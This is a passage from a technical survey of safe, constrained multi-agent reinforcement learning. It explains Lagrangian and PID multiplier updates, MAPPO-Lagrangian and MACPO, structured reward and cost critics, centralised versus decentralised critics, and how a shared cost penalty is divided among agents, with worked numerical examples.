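The designer still has to choose a step size, which depends on the units of cost. If the designer divided the cost and budget in the example by 100 to get an average per step, the excess would be 0.05 and the same update would add only 0.0025.

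A large multiplier causes a further problem, because it makes the whole training signal larger. *CSPO* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to divide the objective by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{J_R-\lambda J_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=3.5$, the reward then has a weight of 0.22 and the cost a weight of 0.78. The best policy for a given multiplier does not change, but the size of the updates no longer grows with the multiplier.

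### Faster controllers for the multiplier

The plain update responds to the accumulated excess, so the multiplier can stay high after the cost has fallen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare it to the integral part of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering, and add the other two parts. In the form that Spoor and colleagues tested, the multiplier is

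$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\max(0,\hat J_{C,k}-\hat J_{C,k-1})\},$$

where $e_k=\hat J_{C,k}-d$ is the current excess and $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+e_k)$ is the accumulated excess. The last term responds only when the cost is rising.

The multipliers below come from four rounds starting from zero, with a budget of 20, $K_I=0.05$, $K_P$ set to either 0 or 0.1, and the derivative term switched off.

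| Cost | Current excess | Accumulated excess | Integral only | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 2 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 18 | −2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The proportional term makes the multiplier react sooner in both directions. In the third round, the integral-only multiplier is still rising although the cost has started to fall.

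Whether the PID update helps depends on the task and the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues tested it on four navigation tasks. With a limit of 10, the plain update kept average cost within the limit in all four tasks, and the PID update did so in one. With a limit of 25, the PID update succeeded in three tasks and the plain update in one. The plain update's failures were small, with a cost of at most 26.7 against the limit of 25, whereas the PID update reached 27.5 in one task where the limit was 10. They used a single set of PID coefficients with no derivative term, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Even the best fixed weight from their sweep failed to keep cost within the limit in four of these eight cases.

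*LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints and found that they tracked the limits stably only in a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this controller, and the paper reports that it oscillates less and gives better results than either in simulation.

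For teams with a centralised critic, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared multipliers that change between episodes with prices that change within them. Their agents were mobile phone users and base stations in a simulated network. Each station had an energy budget and each user a budget for switching stations. The multiplier version held every price constant for an episode and updated it afterwards. The other version kept a running total, or virtual queue, of consumption above the per-step allowance:

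$$Z_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;Z_t+c_t-\bar d\},$$

and used $Z_t$ itself as the penalty weight at step $t$.

A queue starts at zero in every episode, so its penalty takes time to build up. If running a station uses 1 unit per step, the allowance is 0.5 units and the station adds 10 to the reward, a controller that considers only the current step will leave it on for 20 steps, until the penalty reaches 10. A trained policy can observe the queue and reduce use sooner. In the experiments, one queue-based method came close to its final performance after one training episode, but queues could still restrain use too late when the allowance was small. Rescaling the queue's penalty closed much of the gap to the multiplier methods, which needed more training.

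Jeong and colleagues also prove that, with multipliers, the average violation over $K$ training episodes is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes halve the bound. The proof assumes that each policy update comes close to the best response to the current multiplier. The bound applies to the average over training, so some episodes can exceed the budget by much more. To enforce the budgets in every episode at run time, Jeong and colleagues block any action that would exceed the remaining budget.

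### One multiplier or one per agent

A team constraint has one budget, so it naturally has one multiplier, which applies the same penalty per unit of cost to every agent. Individual constraints need a multiplier for each agent, or several if an agent has several limits. Suppose two agents have costs of 5 and 1, and the step size is 0.05. Under a team budget of 4, their total cost is 2 over budget, so the shared multiplier rises by 0.1. Under individual budgets of 2 each, the first agent's multiplier rises by 0.15 and the second agent's falls by 0.05.

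A shared penalty weight lets the team reduce safety cost where doing so sacrifices the least reward. If one agent can avoid a unit of cost by giving up 0.5 of reward and another would have to give up 3, a weight of 1 makes the change worthwhile only for the first agent. Separate budgets may force the second agent to accept the larger loss of reward, but they are the right choice when every agent must stay within its own limit, as with a robot's motor.

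Separate multipliers on one shared cost are harder to justify, because agents with different multipliers no longer have the same objective. One may judge a joint action worthwhile while its teammate does not. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has each agent update a multiplier from its own observations but uses the average multiplier to choose actions. This makes sense if the agents are estimating the same constraint. If they had separate limits, averaging multipliers of 2 and 0 would penalise the agent over its limit too little and would also penalise the agent within its limit.

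*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) keeps separate multipliers but learns how to divide the shared resource. The agents are devices that can send computing jobs to a common server. Each device learns a policy under a limit on how often it may use the server, and adjusts its own multiplier more slowly than its policy. The algorithm changes the limits more slowly still, to improve the performance of the whole system. The method has no centralised critic, but learning the limits would also help a team whose members need unequal shares of a budget.

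### MAPPO-Lagrangian step by step

Gu and colleagues' algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, combines multipliers with PPO's clipped updates and a rule that the agents update one after another.

1. The team acts under its current policies, and the algorithm records what happens.
2. A shared value network provides the reward advantage $\hat A$ of each joint action. Separate cost networks provide the cost advantage $\hat A^i_C$ of each agent's own action.
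3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order and sets $M=\hat A$ for the first.
4. For the agent whose turn it is, the algorithm computes a combined advantage, with one cost term for each of that agent's costs:
$$M^{(\lambda)}=M-\lambda^i\hat A^i_C.$$
5. It changes that agent's policy to increase the average of
$$\min\big(\rho\,M^{(\lambda)},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,M^{(\lambda)}\big),$$
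where $\rho$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one.
6. It updates the agent's multiplier from the estimated violation, then repeats steps 5 and 6. The experiments used five passes.
7. It multiplies $M$ by the agent's final $\rho$ and moves to the next agent.
8. After the last agent, it updates the reward and cost networks.

The multiplication in step 7 tells each agent about the changes its predecessors have just made. Take the lifting robots again, each lifting with probability one half, so that lifting together has a reward advantage of 7.5 and every other outcome $-2.5$. Averaged over A's choices, lifting is worth $0.5\times7.5-0.5\times2.5=2.5$ to B. Now suppose A updates first and raises its probability of lifting to 0.6. Samples in which A lifted get a factor of 1.2 and the rest get 0.8, so B's average for lifting becomes

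$$0.5\times(1.2\times7.5)+0.5\times(0.8\times(-2.5))=3.5.$$

B now has a stronger reason to lift because A is more likely to join in.

The same robots illustrate the combined advantage when both are penalised for the team's cost. A lone lift has a cost advantage of 0.5, and each of the two safe outcomes has a cost advantage of $-0.5$. With a multiplier of 1, the combined advantages are 8 for lifting together, $-2$ for waiting together and $-3$ for a lone lift. With a multiplier of 10, they are 12.5, 2.5 and $-7.5$, so waiting together is now better than average.

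With clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, an action's contribution to the objective stops increasing once its probability has risen by 20% if its combined advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if it is negative.

In their derivation, Gu and colleagues include an extra term in the combined advantage, $M-\lambda^i(\hat A^i_C+g)$, where $g$ is the amount by which the agent's current cost exceeds its budget. This gap is the same for every action. It has no effect on the expected gradient without clipping, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

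$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[g\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=g\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0.$$

Including the gap in the policy objective can change the update when the objective is clipped, because the clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage. For example, if an action has a combined advantage of 2 without the gap and its probability has already risen by 30%, the objective is clipped at 2.4 and the action gets no gradient. With a multiplier of 1 and a gap of 5, including the gap changes the advantage to $-3$. The minimum is then the unclipped value of $-3.9$, and the gradient pushes the probability back down. The pseudocode avoids this side effect by leaving the gap out of the policy objective.

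The multiplier update includes the gap, but scales it by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 5 contributes only 0.05, and the rest of the update comes from the cost advantages of the recorded actions. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) criticises this reliance on the cost advantage, which may take many iterations to become accurate, and adds a separate cost estimator. The pseudocode also resets each multiplier to zero at the start of the agent's turn, so it cannot build up over iterations as RCPO's does. The experiment settings list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which is probably the starting value used in practice.

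### MACPO and its guarantee

Gu and colleagues also developed multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, or MACPO. Instead of nudging a multiplier, it solves a small constrained problem at every update. The method depends on predicting how much a change of policy will raise an agent's cost, using only data from the old policies. For agent $i$ with a new policy $\bar\pi^i$, the prediction comes with a bound:

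$$J^i_C(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi})\le J^i_C(\boldsymbol\pi)+L^i_C(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The surrogate cost $L^i_C$ is the average cost advantage of the agent's new actions in the states that the old team visited. The last term accounts for the different states that the new team will visit. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, taken at the state where each agent's policy changed most. Teammates' policy changes appear only in this term, so if everyone makes small changes, each agent can control its cost by considering its own actions.

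In the theoretical algorithm, the agents update in a random order. Each agent chooses the policy that maximises the surrogate reward minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The policy's cost bound must stay within the agent's budget after allowing for changes made by agents that updated earlier. The policy must also lie in a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy small enough to keep every teammate within budget.

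Gu and colleagues prove that this procedure never lowers the team's expected reward and satisfies every constraint at every iteration. The reward guarantee holds because an agent can always keep its old policy, which gives a surrogate gain of zero. The safety guarantee requires a feasible starting policy, since otherwise the trust region may not exist. The theorem allows the reward to stay the same, so two robots that never lift satisfy it indefinitely, because neither can gain by lifting alone.

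The bound is also very cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If the agents have 5 units of cost to spare, their KL divergences may add up to no more than about 0.00013. In the MuJoCo experiments, the practical version allowed each agent an average divergence of 0.0065, about 50 times that total.

That practical version, which uses neural networks, departs from the theorem in several ways:

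- It limits the average KL divergence over sampled states, not the maximum over all states.
- It drops the KL terms from the cost constraint, including the allowance for teammates' changes.
- It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one.
- It estimates advantages with learned networks, whereas the theorem assumes exact values.
- Its actors see only their own observations, whereas the policies in the theorem depend on the full state.

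The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a trained network is safe at every iteration. When an approximate update produces an infeasible policy, MACPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and only reduces cost:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The vector $b$ is the gradient of the agent's cost, $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes as its parameters move, and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. The step reaches the edge of the region at $\alpha=1$, and the algorithm tries smaller values of $\alpha$ if necessary. With $b=(3,4)$, $H$ the identity matrix and $\delta=0.005$, the full step is $(-0.06,-0.08)$, and the linear approximation predicts that cost will fall by 0.5.

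This step handles one constraint per agent. Du and colleagues extend it to several with a weighted sum of the cost gradients. Satisfied constraints get a weight of zero, and the others get weights proportional to the exponential of their excess, the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. For example, excesses of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because the weights depend on raw excesses, a cost measured in larger numbers can dominate the recovery step.

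### The original experiments

To test the two algorithms, Gu and colleagues built two simulated benchmarks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which each agent controls some of the joints of a robot or a pair of robot arms. In the ant tasks, for example, the cost was 1 whenever the robot came within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

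MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started from unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero, while the unconstrained methods kept violating the limits. MACPO reduced cost more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward, and on the harder ant tasks it earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. Neither algorithm earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in sequence.

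These 2021 results showed that the methods could work on a favourable kind of problem. The agents in the ant tasks all shared one body, so their safety interests never diverged. Later tests on shared constraints gave worse results. With one obstacle, *SafeDiSTL* reports a safe success rate (the share of episodes that reach the goal without breaking the constraint) of 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 8.8% for plain MAPPO.

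## Building a centralised critic for penalised rewards

The simplest critic for a team with a safety penalty is one network trained to predict the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. This works like any other critic if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is fixed. But if $\lambda$ is a multiplier adjusted during training, each adjustment changes the reward that the critic has to predict, so its estimates are soon out of date.

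### Why a single critic falls behind

If the reward and cost in the route problem arrive along the way, after the robot has picked a route, the score for picking a route depends on the critic's estimate of what lies ahead. The fast route has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, so at a multiplier of 0.5 it is worth 4 (ignoring discounting). The slow route is worth 3. If the multiplier rises to 1.5, the value of the fast route drops to 2, but a critic trained at the old multiplier still estimates it at 4, so training continues to reinforce the fast route although the slow one is now better.

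If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the correct value, the critic needs seven updates to rank the slow route first. By then the multiplier may have changed again. RCPO limits this lag by updating the multiplier much more slowly than the critic. This conflicts with PID controllers, which are designed to change the multiplier quickly.

An outdated estimate does less harm when it shifts the scores of all actions equally. This happens in the one-step lifting task, where the critic's error adds noise to the gradient without changing its expected value.

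### Separate critics for reward and cost

Tabas and colleagues compare three designs:

- A generic critic takes only the state as input and estimates the value of the penalised reward.
- An input-augmented critic takes the state and the current multiplier.
- A structured critic estimates reward and cost separately and combines them with the current multiplier:
$$\hat V(x,\lambda)=\hat V_R(x)-\lambda\,\hat V_C(x).$$

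The structured critic relies on a simple identity. For a given joint policy, the expected sum of penalised rewards splits into two sums:

$$V(x,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]=V_R(x)-\lambda V_C(x).$$

Neither $V_R$ nor $V_C$ depends on the multiplier. When $\lambda$ changes by $\Delta$, the true value changes by $-\Delta V_C(x)$ and the structured critic's estimate changes by $-\Delta\hat V_C(x)$, so the change adds an error of $|\Delta|$ times the cost critic's error. In the route problem, the multiplier rose by 1. If the cost critic estimated the fast route's cost as 2.1 when the correct figure was 2, the rise would add an error of 0.1, compared with the generic critic's error of 2.

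An input-augmented critic can also represent the correct values, but it has to learn from data how value depends on the multiplier. Tabas and colleagues warn that it may not generalise to multipliers absent from its training data. This matters in practice because a multiplier that starts at zero and climbs keeps reaching new levels.

Separate critics remove only the lag caused by changes in the multiplier. They still go out of date when the policies change, because $V_R$ and $V_C$ both depend on how the team behaves.

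### How much error the separation removes

Tabas and colleagues also put a number on the benefit. They measure a critic by its mean squared temporal-difference error, the average square of the error $\delta_t$ from the basic training loop. For a single constraint and a randomly varying multiplier, the structured critic can reduce this by up to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(C)+\bar c^{\,2}\big),$$

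where $\bar c$ is the mean cost. The argument has three steps.

1. Write the multiplier as its mean plus a deviation $\Delta$. The penalised reward then contains a term $-\Delta c$. A generic critic has no information about $\Delta$, so it cannot predict this term, however well it has learned everything else.
2. The average square of $\Delta c$ is the variance of $\lambda$ times the average of $C^2$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(C)+\bar c^{\,2}$.
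3. The structured critic receives the actual multiplier, so $\Delta$ only magnifies whatever error the cost critic already makes. If the cost critic is accurate, almost nothing remains.

Suppose the multiplier has a variance of 0.25, and the cost has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The bound is $0.25\times(0.75+0.5^2)=0.25$. For example, the multiplier could be 1 half the time and 2 the other half, with a cost of 2 on a quarter of steps and 0 on the rest. The multiplier is always 0.5 from its mean, so the unpredictable term is 1 or $-1$ on a costly step. Its square averages 0.25 over all steps, which matches the bound.

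With several constraints, the bound becomes $\mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_\lambda^2(\Sigma_C^2+\bar c\bar c^{\top})\big]$, where $\Sigma_\lambda^2$ and $\Sigma_C^2$ are the covariance matrices of the multipliers and the costs.

The reduction reaches its maximum only when the cost critic has no error. In the proof, the actual reduction is the variance of $\lambda$ times the difference between the average of $C^2$ and the cost critic's mean squared error. In the example, a cost critic with an error of 0.4 would reduce the total by $0.25\times(1-0.4)=0.15$. If its error were above 1, as it might be early in training, the structured critic would do worse than the generic one.

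The proof also assumes that the two critics are equally accurate at the average multiplier and that the multiplier varies independently of the value estimates. In real training, the multiplier responds to the team's cost, so the formula is better for judging when separation helps than for predicting how much it helps. Separation helps most when the multiplier varies a lot and costs are large.

Tabas and colleagues tested the result on a small estimation task with linear dynamics, a fixed type of policy and a random multiplier. Giving the critic the multiplier as an input made it much more accurate than the generic critic, and the structured critic was more accurate still.

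### The training loop with separate critics

Their full algorithm, C-MAA2C (constrained multi-agent advantage actor-critic), gives the critic one output for reward and one for each constraint. Each training round goes as follows.

1. The team runs one episode. The algorithm records rewards and costs separately, and replaces each cost with a modified penalty if the designer wants to limit the probability or severity of violations.
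2. For each step, it adds up the next few rewards and the critic's estimate of the reward after that. It does the same for each cost.
3. It subtracts the critic's current estimates, which gives a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$.
4. It computes $A_R-\lambda A_C$ with the current multiplier and uses the result to update the actors.
5. It trains each output of the critic on its own signal.
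6. It updates the multiplier from the episode's measured cost and caps it at a maximum.

The multiplier affects the actors in step 4 but is not part of the critic's training targets, so the critic doesn't need retraining when the multiplier changes. For the robots that lift at random, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 immediately lowers the combined advantage of a lone lift from $-3$ to $-7.5$.

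Keeping the reward and cost signals separate also lets the designer give the cost critic its own discount factor and inputs, such as the running maximum of past violations.

### What the simulations found

Tabas and colleagues tested the modified penalties and the structured critic on two agents moving in a plane. Each agent received a higher reward the closer it came to its own landmark. To be safe, the agents had to keep the sum of their coordinates at or below zero. The landmarks lay outside this safe region, so the agents could not reach them without violating the constraint.

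The experiment tested four versions of the algorithm: the original signed penalty with a generic critic, each change alone, and both changes together. Each version had five training runs.

In one test, the agents had to keep the probability of a violation of size 0.1 or more to at most 0.1. The modified penalty enforced this limit best. Using the structured critic led to safer policies throughout training with either penalty, and combining it with the modified penalty led to the fastest convergence to a safe policy.

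Another test limited conditional value at risk, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. The original penalty made the agents too cautious, so both risk and reward were low. The modified penalty brought the upper bound on risk to its target. Adding the structured critic lowered the measured risk throughout training. The agents' reward rose and then fell, because they learned to approach the landmarks before they learned to back away.

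Tabas and colleagues also measured how far the theoretical upper bound was from the risk of the trained agents.

| Penalty | Critic | Error of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Generic | 18.3% |
| Original | Structured | 11.8% |
| Modified | Generic | 7.6% |
| Modified | Structured | 3.7% |

Each change helped on its own, and the penalty made the larger difference. However, these percentages measure the accuracy of the bound, and a more accurate bound does not necessarily make the team safer. Adjusting the tolerance $\alpha$ could have improved all four figures. The training runs also used few agents and a simple task, and they did not include an input-augmented critic. They show that separating reward from cost works better than ignoring the multiplier, but they do not show how much it improves on giving the critic the multiplier as an input.

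### From individual rewards to a team reward

The agents in these simulations had individual rewards, but the identity behind the structured critic requires only that the reward be bounded, so it also holds for a team with one shared reward. A single $V_R$ then replaces the individual ones, and the error bound follows in the same way.

The benefit may not be the same size when agents share a reward. In the simulations, each agent's reward depended only on its own position, which made it fairly easy to predict. A shared reward depends on every agent's behaviour, so errors in $\hat V_R$ may be larger, and separating out the cost would not reduce them.

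Designers of cooperative methods have adopted the same separation anyway. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses one team reward and estimates reward and cost advantages with separate critics. Zheng and colleagues combine the two advantages as $A_R-\lambda A_C$ under a shared constraint, and Patel and Truong describe such hybrid advantages as common. The separation is also established for single agents, for example in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025). None of these works isolates its effect on a team with a shared reward.

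### What a centralised critic cannot do

Even a perfectly accurate centralised critic may not help agents coordinate. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) compare a centralised critic, which takes every agent's history and action, with decentralised critics, each of which estimates the team's return from one agent's history and action. They prove that both give each actor the same gradient on average.

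The proof is short. A decentralised value is the average of the centralised values over what the teammates might have seen and done:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

The other factor in the gradient, $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. Averaging over the teammates therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

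A decentralised critic does this averaging while it learns values. With a centralised critic, it happens when the actor learns from many samples.

The result assumes that both critics have converged to the exact values of the current policies, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. It also requires the centralised critic to take the agents' histories as input and the actors to follow the ordinary policy gradient. But the theorem allows any shared reward, so it also covers the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. Splitting the critic into separate reward and cost critics doesn't change the conclusion, since the equality holds for each part.

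Lyu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the Climb Game, a standard one-step test in which two agents each choose one of three actions.

| | Agent 1: $u_1$ | Agent 1: $u_2$ | Agent 1: $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents earn the most, 11, when both choose $u_1$. But if agent 2 chooses at random, $u_1$ earns agent 1 an average of $(11-30+0)/3\approx-6.3$, while $u_3$ earns $(0+6+5)/3\approx3.7$. Agent 2 also does best with $u_3$. A centralised critic can represent the whole table, including the 11, but each actor still learns from averages over its teammate's choices. In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of critic led the agents to $(u_3,u_3)$, which earns 5, while a single controller that chose both actions found the 11. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation, and a heavy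 penalty for a lone lift can cause it just as the $-30$ does here.

Move Box has a similar trap over many steps. Two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a near target worth 10 or to a far one worth 100. Teams trained with decentralised critics and with a centralised history-based critic both settled for the near target. A centralised critic that used the state without the histories led the team to the far one. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the errors such a critic introduces, which can occasionally push a team out of a poor solution. Designers cannot count on this effect, because in another task, where two robots had to recycle large objects together, no type of critic led them to cooperate.

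*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives a different example of miscoordination. Three agents must name integers that add up to 10. If all three say 3, the total is 9. Because they share a value function and an objective, they may all move to 4 in the next update and reach 12. The paper proposes a guiding policy that picks the agents' actions one after another during training, basing each choice on the earlier ones. The method keeps this policy close to what the separate actors can reproduce. It outperformed strong centralised-critic methods on a set of 43 tasks, but its problem statement includes no safety cost.

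### More information can mean more noise

Centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, but their individual updates can differ. Lyu and colleagues prove that a centralised critic's gradient has at least as much variance as a decentralised critic's, because the value it assigns to an agent's action depends on what the teammates do. A penalty can increase this difference in variance. In the lifting task, suppose A lifts and B lifts half the time. A centralised critic assigns A's action a value of 10 or $-\lambda$, depending on what B does, while a decentralised critic always assigns the average.

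| Penalty weight | Centralised values | Decentralised value | Variance of the centralised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 or 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 or −1 | 4.5 | 30.25 |
| 10 | 10 or −10 | 0 | 100 |

This comparison applies to critics that estimate the value of actions. When the critic estimates only the value of situations, as in the basic training loop, the sampled reward already varies with B's choice, so the two kinds of critic are equally noisy in a one-step task.

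Lyu and colleagues found that centralised and decentralised history-based critics performed about equally well on most of the benchmarks they tried. An exception was Dec-Tiger, where two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The agents can listen for the tiger, with 85% accuracy, before opening a door, and opening different doors carries a penalty of 100. Teams with a centralised history-based critic learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening. This avoided the largest penalty but gave up the reward for jointly finding the safe door. Teams with decentralised critics did better, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to steadier updates.

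A centralised critic's values are usually easier to learn, because a decentralised critic has to average over teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The theorem's assumptions exclude this practical advantage. Choosing between the two critics therefore means trading errors in the critic against noise in the actors' updates.

### State or history

Many centralised critics take the true state as input and leave out the agents' histories, since the state is compact and a simulator can supply it. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic can bias the gradient. The agents may reach the same state with different knowledge and then behave differently, but a state-based critic has to give that state the same value each time.

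In Dec-Tiger, for a team that listens twice and then opens the more promising door, the state-based value of listening is $-18.175$ whichever door hides the tiger and whatever the agents have heard. But once both agents have twice heard the tiger on the left, opening the right door earns an average reward of 19.93.

The same bias can affect a cost critic. Suppose an aisle is blocked. A robot that has looked will wait and incur no cost, while a robot that has not looked will drive in and incur a cost of 1. If half the robots that reach this point have looked, a state-based critic assigns an expected cost of 0.5 to all of them. Looking does not change the state, so the critic gives it no credit for preventing the collision. A critic with access to the histories can assign an expected cost of 0 to the robots that have looked and 1 to those that have not.

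Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes both histories and state as the default for an unfamiliar task. It is unbiased and often easier to learn than one that takes histories alone, although in theory its gradient has the highest variance of the unbiased designs. In their tests, it usually did best on complicated tasks where the agents observed little of the environment. The state alone is a reasonable input when an agent's latest observation contains nearly everything it needs. A state-based critic performed best in most of the StarCraft combat scenarios they tried.

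### Keeping the critic small in large teams

A centralised critic's input grows with the number of agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) note in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* that this growth is linear for MADDPG, so each agent's critic takes more computation to train. The number of joint situations the critic must tell apart grows exponentially. Separate reward and cost outputs add little to this burden because they can share the same input.

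Jensen and Goppelsroeder's method, MADDPG-K, gives each agent's critic only the observations and actions of the $k$ nearest agents, so the input has a constant size. The algorithm still has to compute distances between all pairs of agents, but this takes little compute compared with running a larger network. In simulated particle tasks, MADDPG-K performed as well as MADDPG or better. Nearest neighbours are a natural choice for predicting collisions but a poor one for a team that must keep a radio network connected, because the link that breaks may be far away.

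Other methods define neighbours by a network of interactions. Let $\mathcal N_i^\kappa$ be the agents within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) defines a truncated value function that fixes everything outside this neighbourhood at arbitrary values $\bar s$ and $\bar a$:

$$\hat Q_i(s_{\mathcal N_i^\kappa},a_{\mathcal N_i^\kappa})=Q_i(s_{\mathcal N_i^\kappa},\bar s_{\text{rest}},a_{\mathcal N_i^\kappa},\bar a_{\text{rest}}).$$

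It applies this approximation to both the objective and the constraint. The approximation is good if distant agents have little influence. In a line of 20 robots with five actions each, a neighbourhood of $\kappa=3$ contains at most seven robots, so the critic has to distinguish at most $5^7=78{,}125$ joint actions, compared with about $10^{14}$ for the whole line.

In the analysis of *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), a larger $\kappa$ shrinks one error term, which scales as $\phi^{2\kappa}$, but increases another factor, which grows with the size of the neighbourhood. Here $\phi$ is below 1 and describes how fast influence fades with distance. With $\phi=0.5$, going from one link to three reduces $\phi^{2\kappa}$ from 0.25 to about 0.016. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) explains that the saving from truncation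 depends on the network. Truncation avoids exponential growth in a sparse network whose neighbourhoods stay small, but if every agent interacts directly with every other, a single link already covers the whole team.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt MAPPO-Lagrangian by replacing the global advantage with a truncated one computed from the $\kappa$-link neighbourhood. With their method, Scal-MAPPO-L, agents can train using local communication and no global state. They assume that influence decays with distance and bound how much information the truncation can lose. They add this loss to the trust-region bounds, update the agents in sequence, and use this to prove that the team can improve its reward and satisfy its constraints.

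In the Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, Scal-MAPPO-L approached the performance of MAPPO-Lagrangian once $\kappa$ reached 3, and in some tasks exceeded it. This is weak evidence about large teams because one of the tasks was an ant with only four agents, each controlling two joints, and in any connected network of four agents, every agent is within three links of all the others.

Truncation is also riskier for some costs than for others. The voltage at a power connection shared by many buildings depends on all of them, even distant ones, so a cost critic limited to a few neighbours could miss most of what causes a violation. With separate critics, the designer could truncate the reward critic and still give the cost critic information about the whole system.

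## Dividing a shared penalty among the agents

A team constraint produces a single cost for the whole team, however accurate the cost critic is. The simplest algorithms pass this cost unchanged to every actor, so each agent receives the same penalty regardless of what it did.

### Why an equal penalty misteaches

Zheng and colleagues give the example of three warehouse robots pushing a large load towards a delivery point, with an obstacle in the way. To get round it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three push forwards, the load hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty. This makes the two robots that were right to push forwards less likely to do it again, and the team may become deadlocked in front of the obstacle.

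A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Robots A and B stand behind the load and can push forwards or rest. C stands at a corner and can push forwards, push sideways or rest. If C pushes sideways, the load clears the obstacle. Otherwise, two or more forward pushes drive the load into it, and the team receives a penalty of 1. If B always pushes, and C pushes forwards half the time and sideways the other half, the load hits the obstacle in half of all attempts, whatever A does.

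The cost advantage is 0.5 for a collision and $-0.5$ for a clean pass. When A pushes, an equal penalty makes A less likely to push again if C causes a collision, and more likely if C avoids one. These updates cancel out over many samples, so the equal penalty is correct on average. But in a batch of ten pushes by A, seven may happen to end in collisions. The batch's average cost advantage is then 0.2, and the update discourages A from pushing even though C caused the collisions. Foerster and colleagues point out that this noise is worst in large teams, where many teammates are exploring at once.

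### Comparing each agent with a default action

One remedy is to ask what the team's cost would have been if a single agent had acted differently. For task reward, researchers call the resulting signal a difference reward. Applied to cost, it is

$$D^i=c(s,\mathbf a)-c\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},d^i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf a_{-i}$ is the list of the teammates' actions and $d^i$ is a default action for agent $i$. The agent then trains on $r-\lambda D^i$ instead of $r-\lambda c$. The second term of $D^i$ does not depend on what the agent did, so within a single step, any change of action that lowers $D^i$ lowers the team's cost by the same amount.

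*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls signals with this kind of alignment "factored". It also defines their "learnability", which is high when an agent's signal depends mostly on its own move. A shared team reward is factored but has low learnability, because the other agents' moves also affect it.

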